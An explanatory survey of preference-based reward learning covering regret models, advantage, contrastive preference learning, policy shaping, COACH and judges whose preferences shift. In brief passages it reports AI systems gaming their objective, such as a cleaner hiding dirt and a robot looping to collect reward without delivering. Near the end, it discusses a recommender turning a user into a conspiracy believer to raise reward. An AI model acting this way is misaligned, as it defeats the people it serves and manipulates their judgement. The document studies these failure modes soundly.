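Suppose a trolley blocks the middle of the corridor, and the parcel robot can pass it on either side and reach its destination in six steps. A judge may picture the robot passing on the left and still not mind if it passes on the right, as long as the parcel arrives. Distance and probability measure how far a behaviour departs from her target, but not how much worse the departure makes the outcome.

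The distance model can be badly wrong about this case. Suppose the robot is directly behind the trolley and can move one square forwards, backwards or sideways, or stand still. Over the first two steps, the right-hand route is 6 units from a left-hand target by the measure that Wilson and colleagues used, while standing still is only 4.4 units from it. With σ = 1, the model predicts that about 94 per cent of the time she will prefer the robot that stands still to the one that goes right. If the target goes each way half the time, both routes are at a distance of 3, but so is waiting one step and then driving into the trolley.

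### Value, advantage and regret

To measure cost, we need a reward function. Suppose each step costs 1 until the parcel arrives. The *value* of a state, V*(s), is the total reward that the robot can expect from there if it acts optimally. Six steps from the destination, the value is −6. Q*(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action *a* now and acts optimally afterwards. The *advantage* of an action is the difference between the two:

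$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

Moving left or right around the trolley has an advantage of 0. Standing still wastes one step, so its advantage is −1, and backing away has an advantage of −2. The *regret* of a segment is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed. The regret model puts the negated regret into the Bradley–Terry rule:

$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{e^{-\text{regret}(\sigma_1)}}{e^{-\text{regret}(\sigma_1)}+e^{-\text{regret}(\sigma_2)}}$$

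| First two steps | Distance from a left-hand target | Sum of rewards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round the trolley on the left | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Round the trolley on the right | 6.0 | −2 | 0 |
| Stand still | 4.4 | −2 | 2 |
| Back away | 8.0 | −2 | 4 |

A judge who adds up rewards is indifferent between all four runs, because each lasts two steps and so has the same total reward. A judge who follows the regret model is indifferent between the two routes, but prefers either route to standing still 88 per cent of the time and to backing away 98 per cent of the time.

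When every action has a predictable result, the values of the states in the middle of a segment cancel, which leaves

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

So regret includes the sum of rewards, but also depends on where the segment began and ended. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* illustrates the difference with two clips of a fast car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and in the other it escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape has reduced the reward so far, so the summing model predicts that people will prefer the clip of the car that is about to crash.

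When results depend on chance, regret uses their average, so buying a lottery ticket is a mistake even if the ticket wins. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one earns either 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better by 0.5 on average, but if the prize were 9 instead of 11, the safe action would be better. A judge who adds up rewards and makes no errors ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last in both cases. A judge who uses regret prefers the risky action when the prize is 11 and the safe action when it is 9, whether the risky action wins or loses. People can probably judge in either way, and the paper suggests that training or the way a question is presented may influence which they use.

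### Fifty people and a delivery van

The same paper tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants judged how a delivery van moved on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each move cost 1 dollar, or 2 on brick, and some squares held a coin worth 1 dollar or a roadblock that cost 1. Participants learned the rules by reading instructions and driving the van themselves. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments.

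The researchers recruited 143 people. They excluded 58 who did poorly on a test of the rules and another 35 who had at least once preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people. The table shows how well each model predicted answers that had not been used to fit it. The loss is the average negative log probability that the model assigned to people's answers, and the last column converts it back into a typical probability.

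| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Sum of rewards | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Start value, rewards and end value, freely weighted | 0.548 | 58% |

The regret model predicts a single answer only slightly better than the summing model does, and neither predicts well. Taken together, the 1,812 answers are about 10³⁷ times more probable under the regret model, but this figure treats the answers as independent, and answers from the same person are not. The researchers also deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, which makes them easier to tell apart. The gap might be smaller on pairs chosen at random.

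The freely weighted model shows where people departed from regret. With the weight on the rewards set to 1, its weights were 0.94 on the end value and −0.53 on the start value. The regret model requires 1 and −1, and the summing model 0 and 0. So the participants cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about what it earned on the way, but they subtracted only about half of the start value, which gave the van some credit for starting in a good place.

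The participants were told what everything was worth, so the study shows how people apply a given goal. It did not test a distance model. A van that heads for the destination usually has low regret and also behaves much like the best policy, so a distance model might have predicted many of the same answers. Pairs of equally short routes, such as the two ways round the trolley, would distinguish a regret model from a distance model.

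The researchers also learned reward functions from the answers and computed the best policy for each. They scored the policies on a scale where random driving gets 0 and optimal driving gets 1, and counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. The regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the summing model with groups of about 18 to 90 answers, and both models always produced it with groups of 181 or more.

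The summing model needed extra data to do this well. Trained on the first 1,437 answers alone, it produced a policy that scored −12.7, while the regret model's policy scored 0.999. This happened because adding the same number to every reward does not change which of two equally long segments has the larger sum. If the reward for each step is −1, adding 2 makes it 1, and the best policy is then to avoid the destination forever. The researchers fixed this by adding segments that ended early and counting the time after the end as worth 0.

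### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most systems that learn from comparisons assume summed rewards and still work well. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by most of the same researchers, examines why. The summed-reward and regret models both add up a number for each step. If people judge by regret, the numbers that best fit their answers are advantages. A learner that assumes summed rewards finds these advantages but treats them as rewards.

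If the advantages are exact, the mistake does no harm. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, so the robot's total can never exceed 0, and it reaches 0 by always taking the best action. At the trolley, the "rewards" would be 0 for left and right, −1 for standing still and −2 for backing away. The robot doesn't need to plan, because each number already includes the action's later consequences.

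Learned advantages contain errors, and comparisons of equally long segments don't determine their overall level. If every learned advantage is 1.5 too high, left and right score 1.5 and standing still scores 0.5. A robot that takes the highest-scoring action still goes round the trolley, but one that treats the scores as rewards and plans ahead can collect points for ever by never arriving. Knox and colleagues predicted that performance would depend on whether some loop of actions earns a positive total. The two methods gave different results in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and the prediction was right in 73 of those.

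They apply the same reasoning to chatbots. RLHF usually trains the model to maximise the learned score of each response as if the conversation ended there. This ignores everything that follows if the score is a reward, but makes sense if the score is an advantage, which already includes what follows. The training procedure is the same either way, but the advantage reading requires raters to consider how a conversation is likely to continue, which the delivery study did not test.

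### How regret becomes probability

To use regret directly, a learner has to work out the best policy for each reward function that it considers, which is slow. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid this by giving the robot a bonus for randomness. In each state, the optimal policy now maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\big[Q^*(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

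Here α sets the size of the bonus, and Q* includes future bonuses. The formula has the same form as the penalised objective behind direct preference optimization, with a uniform policy in place of the starting model. Its solution therefore has the same form too:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z}\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$$

Putting this policy back into the sum shows that the highest attainable value, V*(s), is α log Z. We can therefore replace Z with e^{V*/α}, which gives

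$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\alpha}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

The advantage of an action is α times the logarithm of its probability under the optimal policy. Leaving out discounting, the positive score of a segment in the Bradley–Terry rule becomes

$$s(\sigma)=\prod_t \pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)^{\alpha}$$

This is the formula that *Beyond RLHF* assumes for language models, applied to the actions in a segment. The optimal policy gives lower probability to actions with lower Q*. If Q* is −6 for going left or right round the trolley, −7 for standing still and −8 for backing away, and α is 1, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05. Their logarithms are −0.92, −0.92, −1.92 and −2.92. These differ by the same amounts as the Q* values, so standing still is 1 worse than going round the trolley, and backing away is 2 worse.

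The conversion also works the other way. Hejna and colleagues prove that any policy π is optimal for some reward function once the bonus is included, for example when the reward is α log π. Every judge who follows this probability model is therefore also a regret judge for some reward. With the bonus, comparisons cannot show whether people judge by closeness to a target or by regret.

The bonus also lowers the advantages of actions that are equally good. Left and right, for example, fall from 0 to −0.92. Suppose one robot's segment passes three places where two actions are equally good, and another's passes three places where only one action is good. Both robots act perfectly, so their regret without the bonus is 0. With the bonus and α = 1, their scores are 0.125 and 1, and the model predicts that the judge prefers the second robot 89 per cent of the time. With α = 0.1, this falls to 55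 per cent. This is the same problem that made each of the 100 polite wordings lose to one rude answer.

### Results of contrastive preference learning

The method trains a policy to make the recorded answers as probable as possible under this formula. It needs no reward function, value estimates or planning. Hejna and colleagues give the rejected segment a smaller weight, as An and colleagues do, and here this keeps the policy close to actions in the data. Hejna and colleagues prove that the method finds the optimal policy when it has unlimited answers from a judge who follows the regret model.

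They tested it on six simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer. The recordings came from policies that succeeded about half the time, and a program labelled pairs of 64-step segments by their estimated regret. When the learner received measurements of the arm and objects, it did better on five of the six tasks than earlier methods that learn from recordings. With camera images and many comparisons per segment, it beat a method that learns a reward first on four tasks and tied on one. With few comparisons per segment, the two were about equal. Training on images took 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for the method that learns a reward first.

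The labels in those tests were constructed to follow the regret model. Hejna and colleagues also used human labels for two simulated robots, one that walks and one that hops, with 100 labels for each expert dataset and 500 for each replay dataset. Like An and colleagues before them, they first trained a network to predict the human answers and used it to label many more pairs.

| Dataset | Contrastive preference learning | Preference Transformer | Simpler reward learner |
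|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert | 109.2 | 110.2 | 99.9 |
| Walker, replay | 48.3 | 76.6 | 71.6 |
| Hopper, expert | 109.1 | 86.7 | 88.6 |
| Hopper, replay | 72.4 | 78.9 | 60.2 |

Preference Transformer, which learns a reward, has the best average, 88.1 against 84.8 for contrastive preference learning. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walker replay labels do not follow the regret model, because a single person produced them using rules planned in advance. That may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result and did not test it. The evidence that people judge by regret therefore still comes mainly from the delivery study. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on contrastive preference learning and adopts its regret model.

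### Who was driving?

The advantage of an action is calculated as if every later action will be optimal. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) object in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* that recordings often come from poor policies. Suppose two robots both turn left at the trolley, then one delivers its parcel and the other wanders off. A learner that assumes both robots were driving optimally has to attribute the difference to chance in the corridor, so it learns incorrectly where actions lead.

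Their correction measures regret against the policy that produced the segment, π. The cost is V*(s) − Q^π(s, a), where Q^π is the total that the robot can expect if it takes action *a* and then carries on with its own policy. With the bonus for randomness, they prove that

$$V^*(s)-Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\alpha\Big(-\log\pi^*(a\mid s)+\bar D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\Big)$$

D̄ is the KL divergence between the robot's policy and the target, which is the optimal policy, summed over the states the robot is expected to visit later, with later states weighted less. An action's penalty is therefore its improbability under the target plus the robot's expected future departures from the target. Without D̄, the formula reduces to contrastive preference learning.

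Cho and colleagues compared the methods on the same six robot-arm tasks. The mixed datasets combined recordings from policies that succeeded 20 and 50 per cent of the time. The table gives the average success rate over the six tasks.

| Dataset | Policy-labelled | Contrastive | Learns a reward first | Imitates preferred segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, many comparisons per segment | 68.2 | 50.9 | 62.7 | 58.4 |
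| One policy, one comparison per segment | 71.7 | 51.1 | 68.7 | 55.4 |
| Mixed policies, many comparisons | 57.5 | 34.1 | 52.3 | 42.7 |
| Mixed policies, one comparison | 66.2 | 40.4 | 57.8 | 44.0 |

The policy-labelled method has the highest average on every dataset, but the method that learns a reward first did better in 10 of the 24 individual comparisons. Contrastive preference learning did worse here than simple imitation of the preferred segments, which differs greatly from its original results. Cho and colleagues say that their labels may be noisier than those of Hejna and colleagues, so the large gap between the policy-labelled method and contrastive preference learning may be partly due to the labels.

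These labels also came from a program that estimated regret. A person who watches a short clip doesn't know which policy produced it, so she can hardly allow for what that policy would do next. When the policy is unknown, the method assumes one that always takes the recorded actions. This assumption made the results only slightly worse on recordings from one policy, but much worse on recordings from several policies, where the correction matters most.

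*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the approach to text by replacing log π* with log(π*/π_ref), which brings back the division by the starting model. A language model's next state is the text so far plus the new words, so the environment has no randomness that could be mistaken for a poor policy. The paper argues that regret is still the better objective, partly because it accounts for feedback on intermediate reasoning steps.

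### When the corridor changes

As the example of the polished floors showed, a target can go out of date because it does not include the reward behind it. Cho and colleagues give an exact description of what is missing. Leaving out discounting, a policy π* is optimal for every reward function of the form

$$r(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)+\beta(s)-\mathbb{E}[\beta(s')]$$

and for no others. Here s′ is the next state, and β can assign any number to each state. The last term depends on where actions lead. When that changes, reward functions that used to agree on the best policy can start to disagree.

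Suppose a robot can take either of two corridors, which lead to different lifts, and the target policy takes each corridor half the time. Under one reward function, the corridors are equally good, and so are the lifts. Under another, the right-hand corridor earns 5 less reward because it passes patients' rooms, but its lift earns 5 more. Both reward functions produce the same target. If builders then connect both corridors to the same lift, the robot can still use either corridor under the first reward function, but it should always go left under the second.

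Whether the learner could have known this depends on how the judge compares segments. If she adds up rewards, she prefers segments showing the left-hand corridor in the second case, so her answers reveal the difference. If she judges by regret, she takes the cheaper lift ahead into account, and her answers are the same in both cases. A learner that finds only her target then loses no information, because comparisons made before the change could not have distinguished the two cases.

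Rewards learned from regret can still carry over to new settings if the designer restricts their form. In the delivery study, the learned reward was a weighted sum of six features of the task, so it could penalise bricks or sheep in general but not a particular square. The researchers tried these rewards on 100 other grids with the same rules. The regret model did about as well as the summing model for some amounts of training data and better for the rest. A target that specified a direction for each square of the old grid would have been useless on the new ones. But the choice of features had already ruled out most of the competing reward functions, and a designer who doesn't know which features matter can't narrow the options this way.

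### Behaviour the judge had not imagined

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour, but says this is less true where they lack expertise. The delivery grid was designed to violate the assumption to some extent. Bad driving was easy to spot, but the best route from most squares was hard to find. The regret model still predicted people's answers better than the summing model.

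Suppose the judge believes six steps is the best possible, and the robot finds a shortcut through a storeroom. After two steps, she can see that the robot has only two left. If she compares start and end values, the regret is −6 − (−2 − 2) = −2. A negative regret means the robot did better than the best she knew of, and she should prefer this run to either familiar route 88 per cent of the time. If she instead judges each action by how probable it is under her target, turning into the storeroom looks like a mistake, and she rejects it. The two calculations agree only if the behaviour she thinks is best really is the best. People may well judge either way, depending on whether the clip lasts long enough to show where the shortcut leads.

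A learner that looks for a target can still learn the shortcut if the judge sees it and prefers it, because her answers then make the shortcut more probable. A learner rewarded for quick delivery can find the shortcut without showing it to her. But it can also find ways to collect the reward without doing the job, like the vacuum cleaner that covers up dirt. A robot that copies a target is less likely to do this.

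### What comparisons can identify

One reply is that the reward often could not be recovered from comparisons anyway. The paper proves that when judges add up rewards, even unlimited comparisons may not determine the best policy. The prizes of 9 and 11 and the constant added to every step are two examples. A third is when segments last only one step, as in most language model training, because the judges' answers then contain no information about how much later rewards should count.

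Regret judgements do not have this problem. Optimal segments have a regret of 0 and all others have more, so with enough comparisons the optimal segments rank highest. These segments show which actions are optimal in each state, and therefore which policies are optimal. The proof requires every possible pair of segments to appear in the data, and it covers only the environment in which people made the comparisons.

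A robot runs a policy, so if it stays in one unchanging building, its owner may never need anything from the reward beyond that policy. If the robot's surroundings change, the owner can ask for new comparisons. This would take little effort in the delivery task, where 181 answers were always enough for near-optimal driving when the designer supplied the features. For the robot arm, Hejna and colleagues used as many as 10,000 comparisons per task, even when they labelled only one for every two segments, and answering that many after each change would be a lot of work for people.

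## Does the target stay fixed while the judge watches the learner?

A judge's answers can change even if the building stays the same. During an afternoon of training, she sees the robot improve, gets used to its speed and may learn that it brakes well. A learner that assumes a fixed target treats any change this causes in her answers as random error. Suppose she picks speed 2 over speed 3 in 80 of her first 100 comparisons, then picks speed 3 in 80 of the next 100. Overall she has picked each speed half the time, so the learner infers that she has no preference between them.

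The clearest evidence comes from a different kind of feedback, in which a trainer watches one action at a time and praises or criticises it.

### Praise as a vote for an action

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), treat each "right" or "wrong" as a noisy label of the best action. Their model has a *consistency* C, which is the probability that a label agrees with the policy the trainer has in mind. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is optimal is

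$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

This formula allows several actions in the same state to be optimal. If only one can be, each "right" label multiplies that action's odds by C/(1 − C), which is 4 when C is 0.8, and each "wrong" label divides them by the same amount. Suppose the trainer has called speed 2 right twice and speed 1 wrong once, and has not commented on speed 3. Speeds 1, 2 and 3 then have scores of 1/4, 16 and 1, so the probability that speed 2 is the target is 93 per cent. The robot also learns from an ordinary reward, and it multiplies the probabilities from the labels by those from the reward. If its own experience of the reward favours speed 3 over speed 2 by two to one, the combined estimate still favours speed 2 over speed 3 by eight to one.

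Griffith and colleagues tested the method with a programmed teacher on small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger. When the teacher labelled every action correctly in Pac-Man, the method achieved 77 per cent of the possible improvement over learning without feedback, compared with 58 per cent for the best method that converts labels into numbers. When only 55 per cent of the labels were correct, it did about as well as learning without feedback, and the three other methods tested did worse.

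The learner needs an accurate estimate of C, the trainer's consistency. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021), simulated trainers had consistencies between 0.2 and 0.9, and a learner that assumed 0.8 for all of them did worse than one that estimated each trainer's consistency. With an accurate estimate, the learner can get as much information from a trainer who is always wrong as from one who is always right.

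*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) replaced the programmed teacher with 26 people, who commented on recorded games of Pac-Man. For comparison, a program used one policy that always won to comment on the same games, giving positive feedback on actions that matched the policy and negative feedback on the others. The table gives the learner's average score over 1,000 games.

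| Source of the labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program with one winning policy | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

The program gave negative feedback on good moves that belonged to other ways of winning. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people did better than the program because they approved of several winning strategies. If so, a learner should not assume that a person's target allows only one action in each state.

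### What silence means

The people in that study did not comment on 30 per cent of the actions. Griffith and colleagues' method ignores silence, but *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) treats it as evidence. The paper assumes that the trainer compares each action with a fixed target policy and, with probability ε, misjudges whether the two match. If she thinks the action is correct, she stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise praises it. If she thinks it is wrong, she stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise criticises it.

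Suppose ε is 0.05, μ⁺ is 0.1 and μ⁻ is 0.9, so the trainer usually praises correct actions and ignores wrong ones. The probability of silence is then

$$\begin{aligned}\text{after a correct action:}\quad &0.95\times0.1+0.05\times0.9=0.14\\ \text{after a wrong action:}\quad &0.05\times0.1+0.95\times0.9=0.86\end{aligned}$$

At first the robot considers all three speeds equally likely to be the target. It drives at speed 3 and the trainer says nothing. Bayes' rule lowers the probability of speed 3 from 33 to 8 per cent and raises the other two to 46 per cent each. The robot then drives at speed 2 and the trainer praises it. Praise is 19 times as likely if speed 2 is the target as if it is not, so the probability of speed 2 rises to 94 per cent.

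A learner that expected a trainer to criticise mistakes and ignore correct actions would have drawn the opposite conclusion from the silence and raised the probability of speed 3 to 75 per cent. In simulations by Loftin and colleagues, learners that misread silence in this way usually failed to find the target.

Trainers differ in what they mean by silence. Of the 227 participants whom Loftin and colleagues classified, 125 mainly praised correct actions, 93 commented on both correct and wrong ones, 6 mainly criticised mistakes, and 3 rarely commented. A second version of the algorithm estimates each trainer's habits from actions whose correctness is already clear. In a test where people trained an animated dog to chase rats, this version learned the whole task in 50 per cent of sessions, compared with 23 per cent for a version that assumed trainers comment on everything.

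### The same step, praised and punished

Both methods assume that the trainer's response to an action depends only on her target, not on what the learner usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but fatigue might also explain that decline, so the researchers looked for changes in how people rated the same action.

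Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed them examples. The dog then behaved as described for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, a detour that avoids the green squares. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50, on a scale from punishments such as scolding to rewards such as treats. The table shows their ratings of the first step in the third round.

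| What the dog had done before | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: walked through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright: took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: took the shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a bad dog therefore tended to reward the same step that the others tended to punish. The difference in feedback was statistically significant between the bad dog and each of the other two, but not between the alright dog and the good dog.

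MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback measures an action's advantage over the learner's current policy, whereas the regret model compares an action with the best available one. Under their proposal, a judge's feedback can change while her target stays fixed. Suppose speeds 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0, 2 and 1 to her, so her target is always speed 2. If the robot nearly always drives at speed 1, she praises it for trying speed 3, which is an improvement of 1. She criticises the same action if the robot nearly always drives at speed 2, because it is then a decline of 1.

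This explains the ratings of the bad dog and the good dog. The alright dog did what it had always done, so its advantage is zero, yet people gave it clearly negative ratings. They may have been comparing its behaviour with both its past behaviour and the best route, or they may have lost patience with a dog that kept making the same detour.

### How a fixed-target learner goes wrong

If the judge gives feedback this way, policy shaping can learn the wrong speed. While the robot is still slow, she might call speed 3 right three times, which gives that speed a score of 64 when C is 0.8. The robot then needs several labels favouring speed 2 before it changes its estimate, even though her target has not moved. An action's advantage over the current policy also shrinks to zero as the robot adopts it, so the judge stops praising speed 2 once the robot has learned it. This is a problem for strategy-aware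 learning if the learner treats her silence as criticism, because two silences then more than cancel one instance of praise.

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm for such feedback, *Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans* (COACH). For feedback f on an action, it changes the policy's adjustable numbers θ by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\, f\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here α is the learning rate. Positive feedback makes the action more probable, and negative feedback makes it less probable. Suppose α is 1 and θ is a list of three scores, one per speed. The robot drives at speed 1 with probability 0.8 and at each of the other speeds with probability 0.1. It tries speed 3 and receives +1, so the probability of speed 3 rises from 0.10 to 0.35. Later, when the robot drives at speed 2 with probability 0.8, it tries speed 3 again and receives −1. The probability of speed 3 then falls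 from 0.10 to 0.02. The policy stops changing when feedback stops.

If the feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a policy that no small change can improve. The trainer would have to know the learner's policy to give such feedback exactly, but she can only estimate it from the behaviour she sees.

One of the researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, and then tried the same with TAMER, an older algorithm that treats feedback as examples of a fixed reward. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed on the two that combined other behaviours. In one case, the trainer had taught the robot to stay still near a ball by pressing the reward button many times. A single press later made the robot move away, because it lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying. With COACH, any reward makes the action more probable. The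 trainer knew how the algorithm worked, so these demonstrations do not show how well COACH would suit other people.

### A moving scale or a moving target?

The dog experiment is consistent with a fixed target, because the instructions set the goal and nothing suggests that participants changed their minds about the best route. It does refute a fixed scale of praise, on which an action always earns the same response. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly concludes from this line of work that human feedback is not a reward in the usual sense.

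Pairwise comparisons should be less affected. If two actions start from the same state, the value of the robot's current policy cancels when we subtract one advantage from the other:

$$\big[Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)\big]-\big[Q^{\pi}(s,b)-V^{\pi}(s)\big]=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-Q^{\pi}(s,b)$$

In the example, speed 3 beats speed 1 by 1 whatever the robot usually does. Comparisons can still depend on the robot's current policy, because Q^π is the value of taking an action and then following that policy. A judge might prefer a slow approach to a junction if the robot usually takes the corner badly, and a fast approach once it has learned to turn. MacGlashan and colleagues collected ratings, so their results do not show how much comparisons depend on what the judge has seen before.

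### Preferences that depend on the question

Psychologists have a more serious reason to doubt that a judge has a fixed target. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first bet when they had to pick one, but put a higher price on the second. No single ranking of the bets produces both answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversal among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, and that the form of the question influences the result. If this also happens when people judge robots, the same person may reveal one target when comparing two runs and another when scoring each run separately, even on the same day.

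Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, use this sensitivity to improve the learner's data. They leave the learner's preference model as it is and try to make people's answers fit it. Their participants judged a vehicle on a grid with known rewards, much like the delivery van in the earlier regret study. The researchers tried three interventions:

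1. They showed people the sum of rewards or the regret of each segment. A designer can do this only if the reward is already known, so it served as a proof of concept.
2. They taught people to judge by one of these quantities.
3. They changed only the wording of the question.

The first two brought people's answers close to either model. Changing the wording had significant effects only for some combinations of model and setting. After training, people's answers no longer followed the model when they had to apply what they had learned to a new task. The researchers suspect that the procedure had tired the participants.

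Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. In the grid task, the two are easy to tell apart because the researchers supplied the rewards. With a real hospital robot, the judge may not yet have a view on how much noise to accept to save a minute. If she forms that view while learning how to answer, the training has helped create the target the robot learns. Their review of earlier work also describes annotators who changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. A judge who gives a robot stricter feedback than she would give a person may have a different target for each.

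### Which self should count?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a judge whose reward function can change, and the system can cause the change. They write the function as R_θ, where θ is everything about the person that affects her evaluations, including her beliefs and emotions. Each action can alter θ as well as the surroundings.

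In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he values each round at −100, but the first round makes him a believer, and he values each later round at 100. Doing nothing is worth 0. If each round is scored by Bob's opinion at the time, ten rounds earn −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so a system that maximises this total turns him into a believer against his initial wishes. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks have a goal of this kind.

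If only Bob's initial opinion of conspiracy theories counts, the system doesn't turn him into a believer. But if he already believes them at the start, it keeps showing them to him and never helps him stop believing. Carroll and colleagues argue that this can happen when developers learn a person's reward function once and then train a system on it.

Other methods also favour a particular self, usually without saying so.

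| Method | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy shaping, strategy-aware learning | Every past self equally | Old labels outvote a change of mind |
| COACH | Mostly the latest self | A few careless responses undo earlier training |
| Training people to fit a preference model | The self who had preferences before the training | She may not have formed any |
| Maximising reward as the person feels it at the time | The self at each moment | The system gains by changing her |
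| Maximising a reward learned at the start | The first self | She cannot outgrow her early views |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find fault with all of them. Some reward the system for unwanted influence, and others are so cautious that in many settings the best action is to do nothing. A cautious rule might allow an action only if every version of the person would approve, but Bob's two selves would not both approve of anything the system can do.

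When a judge's preferences change, a designer needs to know why to choose between her earlier and later judgements, and she can't tell from the rewards alone. One judge may accept speed 3 after watching a hundred safe stops and another because she has grown tired of objecting, yet the two may give identical rewards both before and after the change. Most people would trust the later judgement in the first case and the earlier one in the second. For a parcel robot, it would be reasonable to follow the latest judgement if the change came from relevant evidence, and not to reward the robot for changing the judge's mind.

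### Judges who only partly know their target

A judge's answers can also change because she gets to know her target better, while the target itself stays the same. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* describes a rater's competence by two numbers. The first, β, measures how deliberately she chooses. At β = 0 her answers are random, and at very high values she always picks the trajectory that she scores higher. The second, λ, measures how well she knows the true reward. Her estimate ϑ of the true weights θ follows a normal distribution:

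$$\vartheta\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\theta,\tfrac{1}{\lambda^2}I\right),\qquad P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,\vartheta\cdot(\phi(\tau_1)-\phi(\tau_2))}}$$

The errors in different weights are independent because I is the identity matrix, and φ(τ) lists the features of trajectory τ. Suppose punctuality is the only feature and its true weight is 1. With λ = 2, the rater's estimate of that weight has a standard deviation of 0.5, and there is a 2 per cent chance that she gets the sign wrong and prefers late deliveries. With λ = 0.5, the chance is 31 per cent.

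Asking a careless rater again helps because her errors vary, but a misinformed rater makes the same error each time. If her estimate is −0.5 and β is 10, then when two runs differ by one unit of punctuality, she picks the less punctual one 99 per cent of the time. More answers from her would only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong target. The learner needs either the information that λ is low or answers from people whose errors differ.

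For a learner with N recorded comparisons and K rounds of new ones, the paper's main theorem limits how much reward the final policy can lose compared with the best one. Leaving aside logarithms and the size of the task, the limit is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{K}}\qquad\text{with}\qquad \delta\approx e^{-N(1-\gamma)^3/4}$$

Here γ is an upper bound on how often the rater picks the worse trajectory. With 100 recorded comparisons, lowering γ from 0.5 to 0.1 makes the limit about 1,900 times smaller. The formula that derives γ from the rater's competence appears to have a sign error. As printed, it gives a *lower* error bound to raters who know less, which contradicts the paper's explanation.

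In simulations on two standard control tasks, the learned policy lost less reward when the rater was more deliberate, when she knew the reward better and when more answers were recorded. The raters were programs whose competence did not change. A person who learns from watching the robot would have a rising λ, but the model treats her first and last answers as equally well informed.

### Checking whether the target has moved

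The simplest check is to ask some of the same questions twice. Perfect agreement is not the right standard, because a judge with a fixed target still makes random errors. If she picks run A over run B with probability p each time, her two answers agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

For p = 0.73, the rate in the first robot example, the expected agreement is 61 per cent, and for p = 0.95 it is 91 per cent. Agreement of 61 per cent on close pairs is therefore no sign of drift. A better test compares pairs repeated after a few minutes with similar pairs repeated after a few days. If the target is fixed and she judges with the same care, her answers should agree equally often in both groups. With 200 repeated pairs in each group and agreement near 61 per cent, a gap of less than about 10 percentage points could easily be chance.

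A judge who remembers her first answer may simply repeat it. Cederborg and colleagues needed people to assess the same games twice under different instructions, so they mirrored the videos the second time and separated the two viewings. Mirroring also works for the corridor robot if left and right don't matter to the judge. The two clips should also swap places on the screen, so that someone who always picks the left-hand clip contradicts herself every time instead of appearing consistent.

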